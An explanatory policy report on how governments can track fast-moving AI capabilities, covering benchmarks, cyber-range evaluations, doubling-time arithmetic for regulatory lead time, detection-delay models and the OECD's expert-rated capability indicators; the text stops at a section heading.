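# How to track fast-moving AI capabilities for policy purposes

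## What it means to track AI capabilities for policy

Tracking AI capabilities means finding out what AI systems can do and keeping the answer current. A ministry that writes cybersecurity rules or revises a school curriculum has to make assumptions about what AI can do, and wrong assumptions can lead to bad policy. Government institutes, non-profit research groups and AI companies all produce evidence, including test scores, expert ratings and records of use. But evidence takes time to gather, and the systems change in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench a policy that doesn't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm.

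Most of the attention goes to frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, and today's models learn to do this from very large amounts of data. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because more capable models are released.

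People mostly use a model as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface and web access. A model that has a browser and somewhere to run code can finish tasks that it could not finish as a chatbot without those tools. Capability therefore means what an AI system can do when set up properly, and a statement about capability is incomplete unless it mentions the set-up.

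A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 mathematics problems with known answers, scored by the share a model gets right. Because the tasks stay the same, anyone can compare two models, or this year's models with last year's. Evaluation is a broader term for any systematic assessment of a system's performance, weaknesses or likely effects. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers only automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) grades the answers, and describes these as one subset of the field. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, also treats automated benchmarks as one type of evaluation. Other types need people, such as red-teaming, in which testers look for inputs that make a system misbehave,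 and uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

### Capability, adoption and impact

Capability is easy to confuse with adoption and impact, but each of the three needs its own evidence. Adoption is the extent to which people and organisations use AI, and impact is what changes in the world as a result.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week. In some countries over half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the rate was probably below 10%. The leading models did not differ nearly that much between countries, so adoption figures are a poor guide to what the models can do. Test scores are also a poor guide to usefulness. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release test results often overstate a system's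 practical value, because real work is messier than the test.

Mathematics provides an extreme case of capability without impact. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the papers solve the problem in full and another 27% settle special cases. For 42% of the problems, there is a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, at a cost the paper puts very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

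The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of these results. One is a very slightly faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation engineers use throughout signal processing, but he did not expect anyone to deploy it soon. He had no doubt, though, that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find practical uses for some of them. The capability was therefore clear within days, but it had almost no practical impact at first, and nobody could say how long the delay would last. A government that tracked only economic statistics would have missed the advance in October.

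Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, explain why even good tests before release cannot close this gap. Risks come from use, which depends on how people and institutions respond. Users also connect models to other tools, which can extend what the models do in ways testers did not foresee. Governments therefore need separate data on which industries build AI into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses' AI use is one source of the industry data, which no benchmark can replace.

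### Direction: from a framework down, or from observations up

There are two broad ways to assess AI capabilities. In top-down assessment, assessors start with a framework that defines which abilities matter and what each level looks like, then judge where AI stands. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, works this way when its experts rate AI on scales of human abilities such as language.

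Bottom-up monitoring builds an overall picture from many specific observations. The research group Epoch AI, for example, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, scores about 154, with an uncertainty range of roughly 152 to 158. An education minister could use that score to compare the model with others, but not to judge whether it can teach a class, because the index was not built around teaching.

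Each approach can miss important abilities. A framework that includes social skills will show a gap where no good test of them exists, which is useful to know, but it can also omit abilities its designers never considered. A collection of benchmarks covers whatever researchers found interesting or easy to score, which may have little to do with what a ministry needs. Elliott, writing for the OECD's project on AI and the future of skills, argues that a more complete assessment has to combine the different approaches.

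### Timing: one date, or continuously

Whether an assessment is top-down or bottom-up is a separate choice from when it is done. In practice, top-down assessments are often slow and bottom-up ones continuous, because expert panels take a lot of time and software can run a benchmark overnight. But a panel could rate AI against the same scale every month, or whenever a company releases a major model, and a researcher could publish a thousand test scores once and never update them.

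Bottom-up records can go stale even while somebody keeps updating them. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled human would need. An Anthropic essay reposted by the website 53AI quotes METR's result for the company's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Until METR adds longer tasks, a much stronger model would get much the same result, so updating the record would add very little information. According to the same essay, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on a benchmark that asks them to reproduce research results. Fifteen months later they had saturated it, meaning that their scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish one system from another.

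A top-down review goes out of date more obviously. Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026 and drew on evidence from before December 2025. The notable advances they listed included gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that on 20 November 2026 an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof came about sixteen months after the olympiad result. A government that reviewed AI capabilities once a year would have done so once or twice in that interval, depending on the dates.

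Repeated measurement also shows how fast capabilities are changing, which a single reading cannot. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years of its data as over the two years before, and dated the change to April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more rigorously by fitting several candidate curves to the history of four capability measures, then checking how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A policymaker who has only the latest score, however accurate, cannot tell whether the next rule needs to take effect within three years or within one.

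### The proposal that governments should do this themselves

The idea that governments should build their own standing capacity to track AI capabilities goes back to *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic. They observed that companies had spread facial recognition widely before governments had worked out how to regulate it, and that deepfakes (convincing fake video made with AI) had also caught officials off guard. Both technologies had been in research and development for more than a decade, and researchers had published papers and benchmark scores throughout, but governments had no systematic way of collecting them. When officials wanted to know about AI, they convened experts, which Whittlestone and Clark call "too ad-hoc and slow". For inflation, by contrast, governments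 keep regular statistics.

The proposal is based on a distinction between measuring and monitoring. Measuring means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. Monitoring means repeating the measurement over time so that policymakers can see changes and act on them.

Facial recognition shows how bottom-up tests of much the same thing can be one-off, periodic or continuous. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades tested commercial computer vision systems and found that they performed inconsistently for people of different genders and skin types. IBM updated its systems in response to this one-off audit. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups. It indicated that it might do further studies, which would make the audit periodic. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to go on to a continuous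 stream of such results, because vendors keep updating their products and a system that passes a test may fail it six months later.

Expert panels are still useful, and may be the best tool available for a subject about which very little is known. The argument for continuous monitoring is that, without it, a government often won't notice that it needs a panel.

The paper recommends that governments monitor both the AI that companies have already deployed and the research that will lead to the next products. For deployed AI, this includes its biases, its reliability in new conditions and its effects on society. To track research, officials could follow benchmark scores, count publications by field, and estimate how much computing power and money went into notable results. They could also compare progress on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, with progress on deliberately harder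 versions of it. If scores rise on ImageNet but lag on the harder versions, the systems are getting better at the test faster than they are becoming robust. Where no good measure exists, as in much of robotics, governments could pay for one or run a competition.

Whittlestone and Clark allow for outside contractors but want governments to set the objectives and keep the core datasets and tools, partly because staff who do the measuring learn enough to advise the rest of government. They warn that a government might set up a measurement body that has no connection to the right departments and produces numbers that don't help with any decision. To avoid this, they recommend starting with small pilot projects, each with a clear policy need and a known user inside government. One example is to track the deployment of AI on particular economically important tasks, for officials who want to know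 how jobs may change.

The paper also predicts what would happen if governments did nothing. Companies would deploy harmful products that governments lacked the tools to address. The information gap between the state and industry would widen, leading to hurried lawmaking. Private interests would fund measurement schemes that suited them. These predictions are hard to score because the paper attaches no numbers or dates to them, but some later evidence fits the prediction about the information gap. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), which adopts the paper's definitions of measuring and monitoring, found that the UK government still lacked the infrastructure to track AI developments. It noted that OpenAI had released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or the computing power behind it. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published a curve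 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) showing how well successive Anthropic models predict text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had published a similar curve the month before. Kaplan remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data. Five years after the proposal, outsiders still depended on companies to release such figures voluntarily.

The 2021 proposal now looks too modest about access to companies. A footnote says that governments would analyse commercially available systems and would not seek more information than an ordinary customer could expect. That rule would have been little use in November 2026, when models that no customer could buy settled the Riemann hypothesis. *The Closing Window* (2026) asks for more access. It calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, along with legal protection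 for whistleblowers. It lists outside audits and resident inspectors, modelled on those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as further options. It warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew that it existed. But the paper also acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that their results are hard to translate into a level of risk, so an inspector who had every score might still not know which one should trigger action.

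## Deciding what to track and how fast the answer must come

A score is worth tracking only if some result would change what the government does. Tracking should therefore start from a decision, then identify the question the decision depends on, an indicator that helps answer it, and a threshold. Whittlestone and Clark suggest first asking departments what they need to know, then looking for a measuring tool. Starting from a topic such as "AI and cybersecurity" is risky because, as Kristoffersen (2026) cautions in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, the word "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices.

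### From a decision to a threshold

For example, a government might be deciding whether to counter AI-assisted cyberattacks by requiring safeguards such as monitoring how people use a model, filtering harmful requests and banning abusive users.

A government tracking AI's hacking ability needs a more specific question than "How good is AI at hacking?", such as whether a model can break into a reasonably secure company network from start to finish with its safeguards off and no expert helping it. The safeguards have to be off because the government wants to know what the model could do without them.

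The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has two relevant indicators. The first is its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the suite to estimate a time horizon (the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, as in METR's work). The time horizon is useful for seeing a trend, but the tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs. The second indicator is a set of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack through a long chain of steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The ranges are closer to the government's question, but there are few of them. It makes sense to use the time horizon to judge how fast capability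 is advancing and the ranges to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

The threshold has to include the test conditions. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models got further on two ranges the more computing power they could use during the attempt, with no sign of levelling off. A claim that a model can finish a range therefore means little unless it includes how much computing power the model was allowed. AISI caps its narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) but has allowed up to 100 million on a range. A usable threshold might be that a model finishes a range with proper security controls in at least five of ten attempts, within a stated token limit and with its safeguards off. Some laws instead set a threshold on the computing power used to train a model, which is easier to check but a less reliable guide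 to what the model can do.

Models have already met a threshold of roughly this kind. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run with their safeguards disabled, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

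Only some decisions need a capability indicator. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that security policy should respond to demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Labour policy can wait for observed effects such as displaced workers, although the government has to build the retraining and benefit systems beforehand. Sarma and colleagues would fund research and infrastructure continuously, whatever the forecasts.

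### The arithmetic of lead time

If an indicator doubles every T months and a rule takes L months to come into force, the indicator grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) before the rule applies. If the rule takes 18 months, that factor is about 6 for a doubling time of 7 months and about 23 for a doubling time of 4 months. Because T is in the exponent, cutting it by less than half nearly quadruples the factor.

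Estimates of T vary a lot. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for software tasks of 196 days over the long run, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks also matters. METR's figure for the period since 2023 was 165 days before it revised its task set and testing software. For cyber tasks, AISI estimated 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, which estimated 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

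| Estimate | Doubling time (months) | Growth over 6 months | Growth over 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lyptus Research, cyber, since 2019 | 9.8 | 1.5× | 3.6× |
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | 8 | 1.7× | 4.8× |
| METR, software, since 2019 | 6.4 | 1.9× | 6.9× |
| Lyptus Research, cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 | 2.1× | 8.9× |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | 4.7 | 2.4× | 14× |
| METR, software, since 2023 | 4.3 | 2.6× | 18× |
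| METR, software, since 2024 | 2.9 | 4.1× | 71× |

Harm need not grow in proportion to the indicator. A model that can do tasks 20 times as long, for example, isn't necessarily 20 times as dangerous. The formula also fails for scores with a ceiling, since a model at 60% on a benchmark cannot improve 23-fold. The trend may not hold either. AISI describes its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon exceeded both of its trends by a wide margin.

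The formula is probably most useful in reverse. Suppose a government wants safeguards in force by the time models can do 16-hour cyber tasks, and expects the rule to take 18 months. If T is 7 months, the government has to start work when models can do tasks of about 2 hours 40 minutes. If T is 4 months, it has to start at about 42 minutes, when the problem will look minor to most people.

The same calculation applies to an old assessment, with the age of the evidence in place of L. For someone reading the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in December 2026, the evidence is about a year old, so an indicator has grown by a factor of about 3.3 if T = 7 and 8 if T = 4. If that reader then begins a rule that takes 18 months to make, the total delay is about 30 months, and the indicator will have grown by a factor of about 20 (T = 7) or 180 (T = 4) between the evidence and the rule.

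Governments have more control over L than over T. On 19 October 2026 the UK government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen. Industry consultation and secondary legislation were still to come (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Six weeks later AISI announced the Zero Energy result. Governments can issue advice much faster. In the same week as AISI's announcement, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A US proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), falls in between. It would give agencies six months to publish a scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each.

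Open-weight models put a fairly hard limit on how large L can usefully be in the cyber example. Anyone can download and modify these models, and often strip out their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them 4–7 months behind the closed frontier, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar gap using Epoch AI's cyber index. If the gap holds and the government starts an 18-month rulemaking when a closed model first shows a capability, the rule will arrive about a year after people can download an equivalent model. AISI adds that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps on the same schedule.

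### How late a government might notice

All of this assumes that somebody notices promptly. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure some models well after their release, or skip them entirely, because it has limited capacity.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this kind of delay mathematically. It assumes that danger lies on a single scale, y, and that evaluators can order their tests along it. Test sensitivity, r(y), is the rate at which tests at level y detect a danger the system really poses. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. Tests above the system's true level always come back negative, so the estimate can only be correct or too low.

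Evaluators miss a crossing only if every test between the threshold, y*, and the true level, y, is negative. If sensitivity is a constant k over that range, the probability of this is e^(−k(y − y*)). If sensitivity varies, the area under the sensitivity curve between y* and y replaces k(y − y*).

In the paper's illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and AI systems advance one unit per time step. The strong tests are four times as sensitive as the weak ones. (Sensitivities of k = 2 and k = 0.5 reproduce the published figures.) By the time a system is one unit past the threshold, the strong tests have an 86% chance of having detected it, and the weak tests 39%. The average delay is 0.5 steps for the strong tests and 1.5 for the weak. If the indicator doubles with each step, it grows by a further factor of 2.8 during the weak tests' average delay.

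Bova and colleagues then cut sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. The strong tests still miss the crossing only about 10% of the time, but the weak ones now miss it about 40% of the time, up from just under 10%. When the threshold is also moved above level 6, both miss it more than 80% of the time. The weak tests' average delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 after the cut because the average leaves out the crossings they never detect. An agency that published only its average delay could therefore appear to be detecting crossings faster when its tests had become worse.

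Bova and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure, biased estimates and late detection. With constant sensitivity, the estimate settles about 1/k below the truth, which is half a unit for the strong tests and two units for the weak ones. The bias grows when evaluators are unsure how fast capabilities are rising and place new tests near their last estimate. Because that estimate was already too low, the new tests are too easy and the errors build up. Late detection happens when most tests are below the threshold and few are just above it. But if every test is above the threshold, evaluators can't see systems approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current frontier and harder ones.

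Competition between AI companies makes both failures worse. A company racing to release first has less time and money for testing, and this affects the hardest tests most. In one simulation, the early tests are well funded, so the bias shrinks at first, but sensitivity later collapses around the threshold. A few years of accurate estimates could persuade people that they understand the danger just before the estimates stop being accurate.

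These numbers only illustrate how detection can fail. Nobody has measured r(y) for a real set of tests, and Bova and colleagues left a case study for later because published results are hard to convert into sensitivities. Real danger also has more than one dimension. Still, AISI's narrow suite has run out of hard tasks, much as METR's has. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so the suite could not clearly show that a model had reached a 16-hour threshold.

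### When a threshold should trigger a review, and when an action

The model has no false positives, so it can't show the harm a false alarm does. Sarma and colleagues list some harms of regulating too early: compliance burdens that favour large companies, barriers to open-source development, and limits on AI tools that defenders need. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders currently have a temporary advantage and should use AI to fix weaknesses before attackers catch up. OpenAI sells these models, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point seems right. A false alarm that keeps defenders from using the best models for six months could leave weaknesses that attackers later find. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so the harm from a late alarm can be permanent.

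Acting is better than waiting when p, the probability that the danger is real, is greater than F/(F + D), where F is the loss from acting on a false alarm and D is the extra loss from acting late on a real danger. If D is nine times F, the government should act once p passes 10%. A false alarm causes a much smaller loss when it leads to a review than when it leads to a binding requirement, so a review is worth starting at a far lower probability, provided that it leaves enough time to act on the result.

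Sarma and colleagues want explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own. But they are wary of trip wires that set off a policy automatically, because capability thresholds are hard to specify in advance and the right response depends on context. They point out that AI has passed many remarkable milestones without any single one changing policy dramatically. That history also supports using trip wires, since we would expect roughly the same result if governments never committed to a response beforehand.

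AI companies already use thresholds to decide how much testing to do. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a common sequence. Developers first use cheap benchmarks to compare a new model with an older one that they have judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, they test the new model for specific skills that experts think attackers need but lack. If the model has all of those skills, they may simulate much of an attack, with and without its help.

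Anthropic's draft bill for the US Congress sets a much higher bar for blocking a release than for assessing a company. *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter item based on Politico's reporting, says that independent evaluators would assess companies periodically, but the government could block a release only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No benchmark measures that risk directly, so someone would still have to estimate the harm from test scores.

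A review should usually start automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold, a test reaches its ceiling, or the estimate of T changes by a large amount. Automatic action beyond a review makes sense when the harm would be hard to reverse and would probably arrive before a review could finish. Even then, the action should be one the government can lift quickly, such as a short delay to a release.

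In the cyber example, the first completed run of The Last Ones, in April 2026, would have been a reasonable trigger for a review. But a rule that takes 18 months to put in place, started that month, would take effect in October 2027, ten months after AISI reported that models had solved Zero Energy. A government could avoid most of that delay by passing the law in advance and having the safeguard requirement apply only once a model crosses the threshold. L would then be the time needed to confirm the test result and give companies notice, perhaps a few weeks.

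## Rating AI from the top down with scales and expert panels

A simulated network is a good test of whether a model can break into a real one, but no single test can answer a much broader question, such as an education ministry's question of what schools should still teach. The OECD built its AI Capability Indicators for questions of this kind. Experts rate the best AI available at the time on nine scales, each covering a human ability such as language. The OECD took about five years to develop the scales and largely gave up an earlier method along the way. Its account of that method is useful evidence of how expert panels behave when they assess AI.

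### Nine abilities, five levels

Each scale runs from level 1, for problems that AI solved long ago, such as the retrieval behind Google Search, to level 5, for AI that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between differ in kind. On the manipulation scale, for example, a level 2 robot handles objects of various shapes in a controlled space with little clutter and no time limit. A level 3 robot handles objects of varying shape, size and weight in a moderately cluttered space that keeps changing.

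According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The team also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but the OECD left it out of the release.

The main reason for the design is that benchmark scores mean little to people outside the field. *From PISA to AI*, a blog post by the OECD team, gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions. A minister can't tell from that number whether AI is ready for use throughout the economy, and the team thinks nobody else really can either. A minister can at least argue with a rating of "level 3 in language" that comes with a paragraph on what level 3 involves.

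The OECD also wanted a scale that would last. Benchmarks saturate, but human abilities hardly change over decades, so a scale based on them should work until AI passes the top of the human range. The OECD preferred abilities to job tasks, which labour economists often use, because a modern economy has thousands of distinct tasks and most draw on several abilities at once.

The claim of stability is only partly right. Human abilities may not change, but the order of the levels is a guess about which parts of each ability will be hardest for AI, and that guess can be wrong. For example, AI overcomes hallucination (the tendency of language models to make things up) only at level 5 on the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, but it can critically evaluate its knowledge at level 3 on the scale for metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking). The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*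 attributes this inconsistency to experts' differing views of how hard the problem is, and concedes that a later version may need to harmonise the scales. The human benchmark also varies, since some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert.

### How the experts set a rating

Ideally, every level would have a formal test that both people and AI systems had taken. Few such tests exist, so the experts used whatever they could find, including benchmarks, competitions and studies of single systems, and filled the gaps with their own judgement. Benchmarks for vision and language go back decades, but there are hardly any for social interaction and creativity, or for the upper levels of most scales, where the experts had to estimate.

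The OECD gives two slightly different standards for awarding a level. In the overview, AI has to show most aspects of a level consistently and reliably, but in the chapter on method, it has to reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that level. In language, the experts put large language models on the border between levels 2 and 3. The models reasoned poorly, hallucinated and could not learn as they went along, but they got a 3 because they had most of the other features of that level. If all aspects had been required, they would presumably have got a 2.

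| Ability | Rating, November 2024 | The experts' main reservations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 3 | Weak analytical reasoning, hallucination, no learning during use |
| Social interaction | 2 | Chatbots have limited social perception; social robots solve only basic problems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based systems excel only in narrow fields; language models are too brittle |
| Creativity | 3 | Language models alone would get a 2 |
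| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Trouble with unfamiliar information and with judging their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No step-by-step learning from interaction |
| Vision | 3 | Large changes in lighting or in the objects defeat the systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Typical robot arms need highly controlled settings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | No reliable multi-step work or collaboration with people |

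Each rating describes the best AI of any type, and the best type varies by ability. The 3 for creativity is for AlphaZero, a Google program from 2017 that taught itself board games and found strategies that surprised people. The 2 for problem solving is for symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules and is superhuman at tasks like planning logistics. The blog post puts language models at level 1 for problem solving, even though they met some of the requirements for level 3. No single system had all nine ratings, so several would be wrong if the table were read as a profile of ChatGPT.

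A rating of 3 out of 5 also doesn't mean that AI is 60% of the way to human ability. The experts put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones, so every rating came out as a 2 or a 3. The steps between levels can be very large. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* illustrates the midpoint of the problem-solving scale with AI that spots a pandemic in scattered data, runs experiments across dozens of robotic laboratories and proposes a treatment that works. AI at level 2 could improve a great deal without reaching that point, and its rating would stay the same.

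The OECD says the indicators are too broad for evaluating specific applications and are better suited to spotting large shifts in work and education. For example, a government worried about hacking would find no scale for it.

### Ratings from 2024, jobs in 2026

The experts finalised the ratings in November 2024 and the OECD released the indicators on 3 June 2025, so the ratings were about seven months old when they came out. The ratings took account of an early version of o1, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The team left two stronger ones, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, for the next edition.

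The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. It also planned to launch an expert panel that year to cover abilities that public benchmarks miss, with monthly surveys modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists. A notice on Futurium, a European Commission website, lists keeping the indicators up to date as one of the team's two priorities for 2026. But the update seems to have missed its date. In June 2026 the page for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project listed neither new ratings nor a panel, and in July the OECD's summary of the indicators still referred to the first full version in the future tense.

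Work on the other priority, linking the indicators to jobs, led to an exposure measure, which the OECD published on 26 May 2026. It compares what AI can do with what each occupation requires. The plan was to ask people who know a job what level it needs on each scale, extend their answers to other jobs with statistics and AI, and work out how far current AI falls short. The team illustrated the method with teaching, tentatively estimating that adapting lessons to pupils' needs takes level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. Against the 2024 ratings, AI would fall short by two levels in language, three in social interaction and two in problem solving.

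Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports the results for roughly 900 occupations. A low score on the index means a small gap and so high exposure. Office and administrative jobs had the lowest score of any major group, at 0.8, and billing clerks, file clerks and data entry keyers scored at or near zero. Production jobs scored 2.0 and sales jobs 2.6. At the high end, legal and teaching jobs both scored 5.8, and community and social service jobs scored 6.4.

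The OECD's abstract refers to "current AI systems" but gives no date for the ratings behind the measure. The measure most likely used the ratings from November 2024, because the OECD had apparently published no others. Those ratings were 18 months old by then. At the pace METR has found since 2023, the length of software tasks that models can complete would have grown about 18-fold in that time.

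Old ratings could easily mislead a labour ministry. Wealth Professional notes that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by a single level, high exposure would spread from clerical work to computer and mathematical jobs, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. A ministry whose ratings were one level too low would plan retraining for clerks but not for programmers.

Some of the ratings are probably too low now. The experts marked language models down on problem solving because hallucination made them brittle, and they thought this was still true of the early version of o1. By October 2026, OpenAI's models had produced complete proofs that a computer checked line by line, so the proofs could not rely on invented steps. A panel meeting today could hardly give the same rating for that reason. It might still withhold the upper levels, since the teaching example places reading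 a complicated social situation at level 4. The ratings for robots may be less outdated, but this evidence doesn't cover robots.

Even an up-to-date exposure score would measure capability, not impact. The OECD says that the score does not predict job losses, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. *Workers' exposure to AI*, a brief from the International Labour Organization (ILO), adds that exposure measures do not show whether automating a task would be worth the cost.

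### Turning several opinions into one

A new set of ratings would need another round of expert judgement, and there are several established ways to run one. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who worked on the OECD's trials, sort them by how much the experts talk to each other. They range from using a formula to combine the answers of experts who never meet to having the experts talk until they agree.

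Suppose five experts each estimate the probability that current AI could answer a question from a school science test, and their answers are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1.

In a one-shot survey, each expert fills in a questionnaire alone, and the organiser usually takes the mean, here 0.54. This is cheap, works for hundreds of experts and long lists of questions, and prevents a forceful colleague from swaying the group. But four of the five experts in this example are fairly sure of their answers and split two against two, which a reader who saw only the mean could mistake for mild uncertainty.

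The organiser could instead count every answer above 0.5 as a yes. Three of the five experts then say yes, which is a simple majority. A two-thirds majority would take four, so under that rule the panel has no verdict.

In the "classical method" of performance weighting, the organiser first tests the experts on seed questions with known answers, then gives more weight to those who did well. If the two most optimistic experts did best and got 35% of the weight each, with 10% for each of the others, the panel's answer would be 0.72. It would be 0.345 if the two most pessimistic experts did best instead.

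| Rule | The panel's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.54 |
| Median | 0.6 |
| Simple majority | Yes, by 3 to 2 |
| Two-thirds majority | No verdict |
| Weights favouring the two highest answers | 0.72 |
| Weights favouring the two lowest answers | 0.345 |

The case for weighting is that expertise varies, and an equal average ignores this. But meaningful weights are hard to get, and Baret and colleagues add that experts may resent being graded. With AI, somebody who knows last year's systems very well could also score highly on the seed questions and still be wrong about a model released last week.

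The Delphi method lets experts learn from each other without meeting. They answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, for as many rounds as needed. Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform, and the feedback gives people a reason to change their minds. IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate, adds a discussion. The experts answer alone, meet with a facilitator to make sure they all understand the question the same way, then answer alone again, and the organiser combines the final answers using performance weights. IDEA suits questions that are easy to misread, but it takes more organising and has the same problem with weights. Fully face-to-face methods can handle the most complicated questions, but they depend heavily on the facilitator, and a badly run meeting can leave the group more extreme and more confident than its members were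 beforehand.

The right method depends on why the five experts disagree. The two pessimists may not have heard about a recent system. If they see its results and move to 0.8, the mean rises to 0.8 and every rule in the table gives a favourable answer. Or the optimists may be imagining a system built for this particular test, while the pessimists imagine one that can handle any science question. Then no formula will help, and the organiser has to rewrite the question. The organiser can't distinguish these cases from numbers alone, so should at least ask people for their reasons.

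Some organisers combine a survey with a discussion. The ILO (2025) asked 1,640 workers in Poland about the potential for automating 2,861 work tasks, and got 52,558 answers. Each worker rated only a small part of the list, about 32 tasks on average, and each task got about 18 ratings. The ILO then compared the results with those of a smaller group of international experts, who held several rounds of Delphi-style discussion. This design works because there are plenty of workers to ask, but the OECD found that people who can judge the state of the art in AI are much scarcer.

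### The OECD's trials

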